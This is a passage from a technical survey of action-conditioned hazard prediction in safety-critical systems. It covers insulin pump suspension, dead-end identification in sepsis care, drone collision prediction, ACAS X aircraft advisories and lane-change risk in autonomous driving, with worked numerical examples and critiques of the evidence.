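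Stopping insulin could also cause harm, including ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. *Fear of hypoglycemia* describes a study of 21 children in which predictive suspension reduced the risk of low blood sugar without increasing ketoacidosis or significantly worsening glucose control. That is reassuring, but 21 children are too few to rule out a rare complication.

When an insulin pump suspends delivery because it forecasts low glucose, counting the lows that follow doesn't show how often the forecast was right. Pinsker, Bartee and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive Low-Glucose Suspend Necessitates Less Carbohydrate Supplementation to Rescue Hypoglycemia*, recorded 59 suspensions in ten adults, and only 5 were associated with low glucose. Each of the other 54 could be a low that the pump prevented or a false alarm.

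A forecast of this kind is close to an estimate of state-only risk. It predicts what will happen if the pump continues as it is, and the response to a predicted low is always to stop insulin. This works because giving no insulin always carries the lowest risk of low glucose, so the pump doesn't need to rank doses.

But the fixed response can come too late. Suppose the patient in the insulin-on-board example has a low limit of 60 mg/dL and receives 0.5 units of background insulin an hour. After the extra 1-unit dose, the pump predicts a reading of 80 and stops the background insulin at the 30-minute mark. Two hours without it hold glucose at 75 instead of letting it fall to 50. After a 2-unit dose, the pump stops the background insulin within 15 minutes, but glucose still drops to 58 by the two-hour mark. A controller that compared doses in advance could have rejected the 2-unit dose. It could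 also choose a dose for a patient with high glucose, which a rule for stopping insulin can't do.

### Medical dead-ends

In intensive care, no single treatment is reliably the safest. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) look for treatments to avoid rather than the best one. A dead-end is a state from which the patient will die whatever doctors do next, though death may be many hours away.

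Their method learns two value functions without a discount. The first, $Q_D$, gives −1 for a death and 0 otherwise. With exact values,

$$P_D+F_D+M_D=-Q_D(s,a)$$

where $P_D$ is the probability that treatment $a$ leads to a dead-end, $F_D$ is the probability of immediate death, and $M_D$ is the probability of a later death by bad luck despite the best care. The sum is the lowest achievable risk of death after that treatment, so this is an action-conditioned hazard with the safest continuation and no time limit. The second function, $Q_R$, gives +1 for recovery and estimates the highest achievable chance of it.

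A policy $\pi$ is then secure if it chooses each treatment with probability

$$\pi(s,a)\le 1+Q_D(s,a)$$

A policy may use a treatment with an 80% risk of death at most 20% of the time. This requirement is weak by itself, because a policy could still choose a treatment with a 30% risk 70% of the time when a safer one is available. In a true dead-end, the limit is zero for every treatment, so no policy can meet it.

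Fatemi and colleagues applied the method to MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records, using 19,611 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Of these patients, 1,881 died. They divided the records into four-hour steps and defined 25 possible treatments, each combining one of five levels of intravenous fluid with one of five levels of drugs that raise blood pressure. One network summarised each patient's history, and two others estimated $Q_D$ and $Q_R$.

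A treatment gets a red flag if its estimated risk of death is at least 25% and its estimated chance of recovery is at most 75%. A state gets one if the median values across all treatments meet the same thresholds. A red flag is a much weaker claim than a dead-end, where the risk of death is 100% by definition.

The method flagged more than 12% of the treatments given to dying patients 24 hours before death, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. At 48 hours, it identified 2.7% of the patients who died as in a dead-end, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%. If the 48-hour rates apply to the whole test group of 282 patients who died and 2,660 who survived, the method flagged about 8 who died and 5 who survived. Those 5 can't have been in a dead-end, because they lived. Fatemi and colleagues warn against treating red flags as exact.

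They also examined 151 patients around the time of their first red or yellow flag (yellow is the looser warning). The estimated values began to change 4 to 8 hours before the flag, and the networks rated other treatments safer than the ones doctors chose.

Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the full distribution of outcomes and average only the worst share. They report warnings 10 hours earlier on average and 20% more detections. Part of this gain may come from extra caution. When the only outcomes are death and survival, and the true risk of death is 5%, half of the worst tenth of outcomes are deaths, so the score becomes 50%. If the estimates were exact, averaging the worst outcomes would have the same effect as lowering the threshold on the original risk. Their method also penalises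 high values for treatments that are rare in the records, which could help in a way that a lower threshold can't.

### Why agreement with past deaths is not enough

A predictor can match past deaths well and still lead to harmful treatment decisions. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are very ill and have a 60% risk of death, while the others have a 10% risk. Doctors give a drug to 80% of the very ill patients and 20% of the others. Even if the drug does nothing, 50% of those who receive it die, compared with 20% of those who don't. If it prevents a fifth of deaths among those who receive it, 40% of them still die, so the drug looks dangerous even though more patients would die without it.

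This is confounding again, by severity of illness instead of unrecorded meals. Fatemi and colleagues argue that survivors and non-survivors were similar before their first flag, both in the networks' estimates and on a standard severity score. That makes a large difference in recorded severity less likely, but it can't rule out an unrecorded one. The safer alternatives are also uncertain, because the same networks rated them and nobody observed what would have happened to those patients under them. Fatemi and colleagues had not tested the method on another hospital's data or asked doctors to review its advice.

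Simulators avoid this problem and can test how well a predictor ranks doses, but only for simulated patients. Kwon and colleagues note that an unannounced meal or acute stress could invalidate their shield's forecasts.

Hospital records contain the complications that simulators leave out. They can show that a predictor is wrong, as the flagged survivors do, and they can test its accuracy for treatments that doctors chose, but they can't establish what would happen if doctors started following it.

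A randomised trial could answer that by showing the warnings to some doctors and not others. It would measure the combined effect of the predictor and the doctors' response to it, but not whether the estimated hazard of each treatment was correct. Randomised trials are practical for insulin pumps because low blood sugar is common, and those in the systematic review had between 55 and 247 participants each. Deaths from sepsis are much rarer, and 9.6% of patients in the dead-end study died. A trial would need about 14,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-tenth reduction in deaths.

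## Predicting the hazard of a manoeuvre in collision avoidance

A small drone can crash many times at little cost while it learns, and each crash comes within seconds of the manoeuvre that caused it, so manoeuvres are much easier to label than doses. Kahn and colleagues trained a network to predict collisions from a camera image and a series of planned commands. They cut each recorded trip into short stretches and labelled a stretch 1 if the robot hit something during it and 0 otherwise.

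The drone's planner compared 190 straight flights at various speeds and angles. It took the first step of the flight with the lowest cost, then compared all 190 again from the new position.

### Adding uncertainty to the predicted risk

A low predicted risk may only mean that the network has no experience of such a place. Kahn and colleagues therefore trained several networks, each on a different random sample of the records, and also switched off random units in each network (a technique called dropout). Where the networks have little data, their outputs tend to disagree. The planner adds this disagreement to the risk:

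$$\tilde P=L(\mu+\lambda\sigma),\qquad L(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the networks' raw outputs, $L$ converts a raw output into a probability, and $\lambda$ sets the amount of caution. The planner adds the disagreement before the conversion because $L$ is almost flat where its output is near 0 or 1, so converting first would hide much of the disagreement. It then multiplies $\tilde P$ by the square of the speed and adds a penalty for poor progress on the task.

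Suppose a drone can pass a pillar on the left, where it has flown often, or on the right, where it hasn't. The mean output is −2 on both sides, which corresponds to a collision risk of 12%. The standard deviation is 0.5 on the left and 2 on the right. With $\lambda$ = 1, the adjusted risks are 18% on the left and 50% on the right, so at equal speed the drone goes left. If it had to go right, flying at 60% of that speed would reduce the collision cost to that of the left side. The drone therefore slows down in unfamiliar places without needing a separate rule for them.

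In simulation, a drone had to fly past a single cylinder at 0.5 m/s. Without the uncertainty term, it reached nearly that speed but crashed at high speed during training. Adding the term lowered its crash speeds, although too large a $\lambda$ slowed learning. The most useful comparison replaced the uncertainty with a constant, which makes the drone equally cautious everywhere. Small constants did not improve safety, and a large one improved it only by greatly reducing performance. This is good evidence that the disagreement identified risky places.

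The results on real robots are weaker. A drone flying around one obstacle had far fewer collisions with the uncertainty term, but it also took longer to learn to fly fast. A pilot took over before each likely crash, and each takeover counted as a collision in the training data, so those labels depend on the pilot's judgement. A model car had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 m/s with the term, based on two training runs with each method. The trained car avoided collisions in only about 70% of its trips, with or without the term.

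### Scoring a library of manoeuvres

ORACLE is a flight planner that Nguyen, Fyhn and colleagues (2022), in *Motion Primitives-based Navigation Planning using Deep Collision Prediction*, built for drones without a map or a reliable position. Its inputs are a depth image, which gives the distance to whatever is visible at each pixel, and an estimate of the drone's speed and turning rate. The planner has a fixed library of manoeuvres, 64 in the timing test, each with a constant speed and steering angle. For every manoeuvre, the network predicts the probability of a collision at each of the next 18 steps, and the planner combines these into a score:

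$$c=\sum_{i=1}^{18}p_i\,e^{-\lambda(i-1)}$$

In this formula, $\lambda$ sets how quickly the weights decrease with each step. The training labels stay at 1 after a crash, so an early crash adds more and larger terms to the sum. If $\lambda$ were 0.1, a certain crash at step 5 would score 5.3 and a certain crash at step 15 would score 0.9, the same as a 16% chance of a crash at step 5. Giving early crashes more weight makes sense for a planner that can still change course before step 15, but it means the score isn't a probability.

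The drone's estimate of its own speed may also be wrong, so ORACLE runs the network with several plausible speeds and turning rates, a method called the unscented transform, and repeats this with different units switched off. It then adds a multiple of the scores' standard deviation to their average.

Suppose the drone could be flying at 0.8, 1.0 or 1.2 m/s, with equal probability. A sharp turn scores 0.2 at the two lower speeds but 0.8 at the highest, because the drone would swing wide into a wall. Flying straight scores 0.3 at every speed. A planner that used only the middle speed would turn. Across all three speeds, the average score is 0.4 for turning and 0.3 for flying straight. Adding one standard deviation raises the score for turning to 0.68 and leaves the other at 0.3, so ORACLE would fly straight.

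ORACLE discards every manoeuvre whose score exceeds the lowest score by more than a fixed margin, then picks the remaining manoeuvre closest to the goal direction. As with shields that use a relative limit, at least one manoeuvre always passes, even if every manoeuvre leads to a crash.

Nguyen and colleagues trained the network on about 1.5 million simulated examples. They compared ORACLE with a version that ignored both kinds of uncertainty in 20 simulated flights of up to 100 seconds each. With familiar obstacles and perfect speed estimates, neither version crashed. With new obstacles and a speed estimate that was 1 m/s too low, the simpler version crashed in all 20 flights and ORACLE in 10. The difference is too large to be due to chance, but the test doesn't show which kind of uncertainty mattered. The network, trained only in simulation, also guided a real drone through a cluttered corridor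 and 110 m of a dark mine.

### From corridors to forests

Depth cameras often miss thin obstacles such as wires and branches. In *Semantically-enhanced Deep Collision Prediction for Autonomous Navigation using Aerial Robots*, Kulkarni, Nguyen and Alexis (2023) therefore trained a separate encoder that gave extra weight to thin objects. On real images, it reconstructed those objects with 59% less error than an ordinary encoder. In simulated flights of 150 m, the new planner completed 95, 80 and 60% of runs as the obstacles became denser, compared with 95, 75 and 45% for ORACLE. Each setting had 20 runs, so the largest difference is only three flights, which could easily be chance.

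*Deep Learning-based Robust Autonomous Navigation of Aerial Robots in Dense Forests* (Del Col, Karjalainen and colleagues, 2025) extended this line of work to more demanding field tests. The drone scores 256 manoeuvres with three networks and averages the results. It made 15 flights of 60 m in each of three Finnish forests.

| Forest | Planner with the thin-obstacle encoder | Planner by Del Col and colleagues |
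|---|---|---|
| Medium | – | 15 of 15 |
| Difficult | 5 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Very difficult | – | 12 of 15 |

The improvement in the difficult forest is far too large to be due to chance. But Del Col and colleagues also added sideways movement, better position estimates, repair of gaps in the depth image, a rule against indecisive steering and faster computing, so better hazard prediction may have contributed little.

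Del Col and colleagues also added a check with no learned parts, because the network sometimes proposed unsafe commands. The check divides the depth image into sectors and blocks any direction in which too many pixels are closer than a set distance, with a margin for the drone's width. When no direction is safe, the drone stops and turns on the spot to look for one. They describe this as a formal guarantee of safety, but it covers only obstacles that appear in the depth image, and in the very difficult forest many branches were too thin for the camera to detect reliably.

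Some newer flight systems do not output a hazard for each manoeuvre. *Neural-Primitive* (2026) describes a network that learns to imitate an expert program that removes colliding manoeuvres from a library and picks the best of the rest. In *Aerial Gym Simulator* (2025), a policy converts the encoded depth image directly into commands, and it flew a real drone through a cluttered corridor at an average of 1.5 m/s. Such a policy can fly well, but it gives the operator no risk estimate on which to set a limit.

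### Robots that predict risk for one action or none

A household robot in a simulator often has only one dangerous action. In *Collision-Aware Object-Goal Visual Navigation via Two-Stage Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Lian and Zhang (2025) trained a robot to find objects in simulated rooms, where it could turn, tilt its camera or move 25 cm forward. Only moving forward could cause a collision, so their network predicts the risk of that action alone. This covers all the collision risk at the next step, but it doesn't show whether turning left or right would lead to a better path.

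Training has two stages. The robot first explores without any penalty for collisions, which gives the predictor plenty of collisions to learn from. Wang and colleagues then freeze the predictor, pass its output to the policy and penalise collisions. For one navigation model, this raised the share of runs that found the object without a collision from 60.0% to 65.3%. Two-stage training without the predictor reached 63.3%, so the predictions added 2 percentage points. When the predictor kept learning throughout training and there was no collision penalty, the share was 60.2%, although the robot did very well in the training rooms. Wang and colleagues suspect overfitting, because collisions became rare and the policy relied on predictions that were less accurate in new rooms.

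On a real robot, the full method succeeded in 12 of 15 trials, compared with 4 for the two stages without prediction and none for the original policy. These trials used a laser sensor to detect possible collisions, so they show that a good warning helps the policy, but not that the network can provide one from camera images.

DevGRU (Han, Kim and Kim, 2026) is a robot navigation system that predicts collision risk from the current depth image alone. The robot follows a stored route of intermediate goals, and errors in its estimated position gradually shift these goals towards the walls. A second network proposes a path and a corrected position for the next goal. When the predicted risk is high, the robot applies the same correction to all later goals.

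A state-only score can work here because the robot uses it only to decide whether to correct the route, not to choose a path.

DevGRU scored 0.80 over nine indoor routes on a measure that gives no credit for failed runs and less credit for detours. The best competing method scored 0.60. In a separate test on two routes, removing the goal correction lowered the score from 0.73 to 0.49. Han and colleagues didn't test a version that corrected the goals at every step regardless of risk, so it's unclear how much the collision predictor helps.

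### Aircraft advisories calculated in advance

Airliners carry TCAS II, a system that uses hand-written rules to tell pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its planned successor is the ACAS X family, which Rosenkrans (2014) described in *ACAS X* as a major redesign that keeps a familiar cockpit display.

ACAS X doesn't learn from crashes. Engineers write a probabilistic model of how two aircraft may move and how pilots respond to instructions. A computer then works backwards through the possible encounters, much as it does for a probabilistic shield, and stores the expected cost of each advisory in each state. A near-collision costs a great deal, and an unnecessary alert costs a little. In flight, the system only has to look up these costs and average them over the states the aircraft might be in:

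$$C(a)=\sum_i w_i\,C(s_i,a)$$

where $w_i$ is the probability of state $s_i$. In the following invented example, another aircraft is approaching from slightly below. There is a 70% chance that it is flying level and a 30% chance that it is climbing.

| Advisory | Cost if the other is level | Cost if the other is climbing | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 | 15 |
| Climb | 4 | 15 | 7.3 |
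| Descend | 60 | 10 | 45 |

The system advises a climb, although this is not the best choice in either state. If the other aircraft were certainly level, no advisory would be needed, and if it were certainly climbing, descending beneath it would be better. The calculation assumes that the uncertainty will disappear before the next decision, which is a mild assumption when new measurements arrive about once a second.

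An encounter between two aircraft takes only a few numbers to describe, such as their altitudes, vertical speeds and the time until they meet, so the table stays a manageable size. A drone in a forest would need a table covering every arrangement of branches, which is why ORACLE uses a network instead.

Sources disagree about whether ACAS X is in service. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an equipment standard for two versions, Xa and Xo, in February 2020 and stopped accepting new applications for TCAS II in March 2022. A later, undated FAA presentation lists no certifications under the new standard. The FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (November 2024) gave airlines guidance on both TCAS II and ACAS X. AVweb's *FAA Advisory Circular Opens The Door For TCAS Upgrade* reported that ACAS X was not mandatory and would probably enter use over the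 next few years. However, the International Federation of Airworthiness states that ACAS X has been operating on commercial aircraft for years.

The FAA is the better source on its own approvals, though it may have granted some since the presentation. According to the presentation, ACAS X protects better than its predecessor. If no certified system was flying then, this claim must be based on simulated encounters and test flights.

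### When other drivers react

Two aircraft with these systems can exchange messages so that one climbs while the other descends. Drivers usually have no such link, and what they do next depends on what the car does. Let $y$ be a possible future motion of the other vehicles. The hazard of imposing action $a$ is

$$P(V\mid H_t,do(a))=\sum_y P(V\mid a,y)\,P(y\mid H_t,do(a))$$

Many systems forecast traffic first and then check each manoeuvre against the forecast. This replaces the last factor with $P(y\mid H_t)$, as if the other drivers would behave the same way whatever the car did. The result can overstate or understate the hazard. In the first row of the table, the merging car needs the driver behind to slow down. In the second, it has enough room unless that driver speeds up to close the gap.

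| Merge | Driver's behaviour if the car stays in lane | Driver's behaviour if the car merges | Hazard if the forecast ignores the merge | Actual hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense traffic | Slows 10% of the time | Slows 95% of the time | 90% | 5% |
| Open gap | Speeds up 1% of the time | Speeds up 15% of the time | 1% | 15% |

The forecasts in the table come from cars that stayed in their lane. With a 10% limit, a car that used them would reject the safe merge and attempt the dangerous one. In dense traffic it might never merge, because every gap would look too small.

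Adding the manoeuvre to the forecast's input is necessary but may not be enough. Human drivers often merge after another driver waves or makes eye contact, and the records may not include these signals. A model trained on those records would overestimate how often drivers make room. This is the same kind of confounding as with unrecorded meals.

*SCOPE* (Xie and Dames, 2024) predicts where people and objects will be around a robot without taking a candidate action as input. Its network uses about a second of laser readings and the robot's own recent motion. Xie and Dames report that these forecasts made navigation through crowds safer. The forecasts can reflect how people have already responded to the robot, but they can't show whether people would step aside if the robot moved forward.

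Simple safety rules can contain the same assumption. Time to collision, a common measure in driving, is the time until two vehicles would collide if neither changed speed. A car 10 m behind another and closing at 4 m/s has a time to collision of 2.5 s. If its driver accelerates until it is closing at 8 m/s, the same gap gives 1.25 s.

In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic* (2026), a simulated automated car had to join a line of closely spaced vehicles. A controller trained without a penalty for risky manoeuvres often crashed in dense traffic. Adding a shield that blocked any lane change with a time to collision below 2 s to the vehicle in front or behind cut collisions to fewer than one in a thousand attempts. The car abandoned the risky merges instead, which is a good outcome if it can try again later, but less so at the end of a slip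 road.

A rule can also include a simple model of how other drivers react. The lane-change rule in *Knowledge-Data-Dual-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Control in Mixed Traffic* (2026) compares the accelerations of the car and the vehicles behind it in both lanes, before and after the change, so it counts the braking that a merge would impose on others. It assigns a probability of zero to changes that leave too little distance. The rule still relies on one predicted response, so it doesn't cover a driver who speeds up out of annoyance.

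Other driving systems predict which manoeuvres would cause a conflict and remove them before the policy can choose one. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a study in which a car at simulated intersections masked actions using predictions of the other vehicles' motion. The car learned to cross without collisions, although the safety guarantee was only probabilistic. *Attention and Risk-Aware Decision Framework for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2025) applies a similar check to lane changes. It models the lane change as a smooth curve, compares the curve with the other vehicle's path and discards the manoeuvre if the comparison fails a fixed safety threshold.

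Overtaking is harder to judge because the danger may come later. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes it as a sequence of moving out, passing and returning to the lane. Moving out may carry no immediate risk, but the car may be unable to return if the vehicle it is passing accelerates. As with the car that delays braking, a prediction with a short horizon would miss this danger.

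### Simulation, field trials and operational records

Simulation can replay the same encounter with different manoeuvres and produce enough crashes to train a network, as it did for ORACLE. For a drone among fixed obstacles, the main concern is whether the simulated images and flight are realistic. A driving simulator also needs people who behave realistically. If its drivers always brake for a merging car, a controller can learn to force its way in without ever crashing in simulation.

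Field trials include faults that simulators leave out, but they usually consist of only a few runs. An earlier version of the planner with the thin-obstacle encoder crossed about 60 m of dense Finnish forest in a single demonstration flight. When Del Col and colleagues tested that planner repeatedly in another forest, it completed only a third of its flights. Their own 15 successes in 15 flights are still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 18%.

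Operational records can cover far more encounters, which matters when failures are rare. Showing that a system fails less than once in a million encounters, at the same confidence, takes about three million encounters without a failure. But like the records of insulin pumps that suspend delivery, operational records don't show what would have happened without the intervention. If two aircraft pass safely after an advisory to climb, they might also have passed safely without it.

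Engineers can still use records of ordinary journeys to test the assumptions behind a hazard estimate. Airlines can measure how long pilots take to follow an advisory, and carmakers can count how often drivers slow down, hold their speed or accelerate when a car begins to merge.
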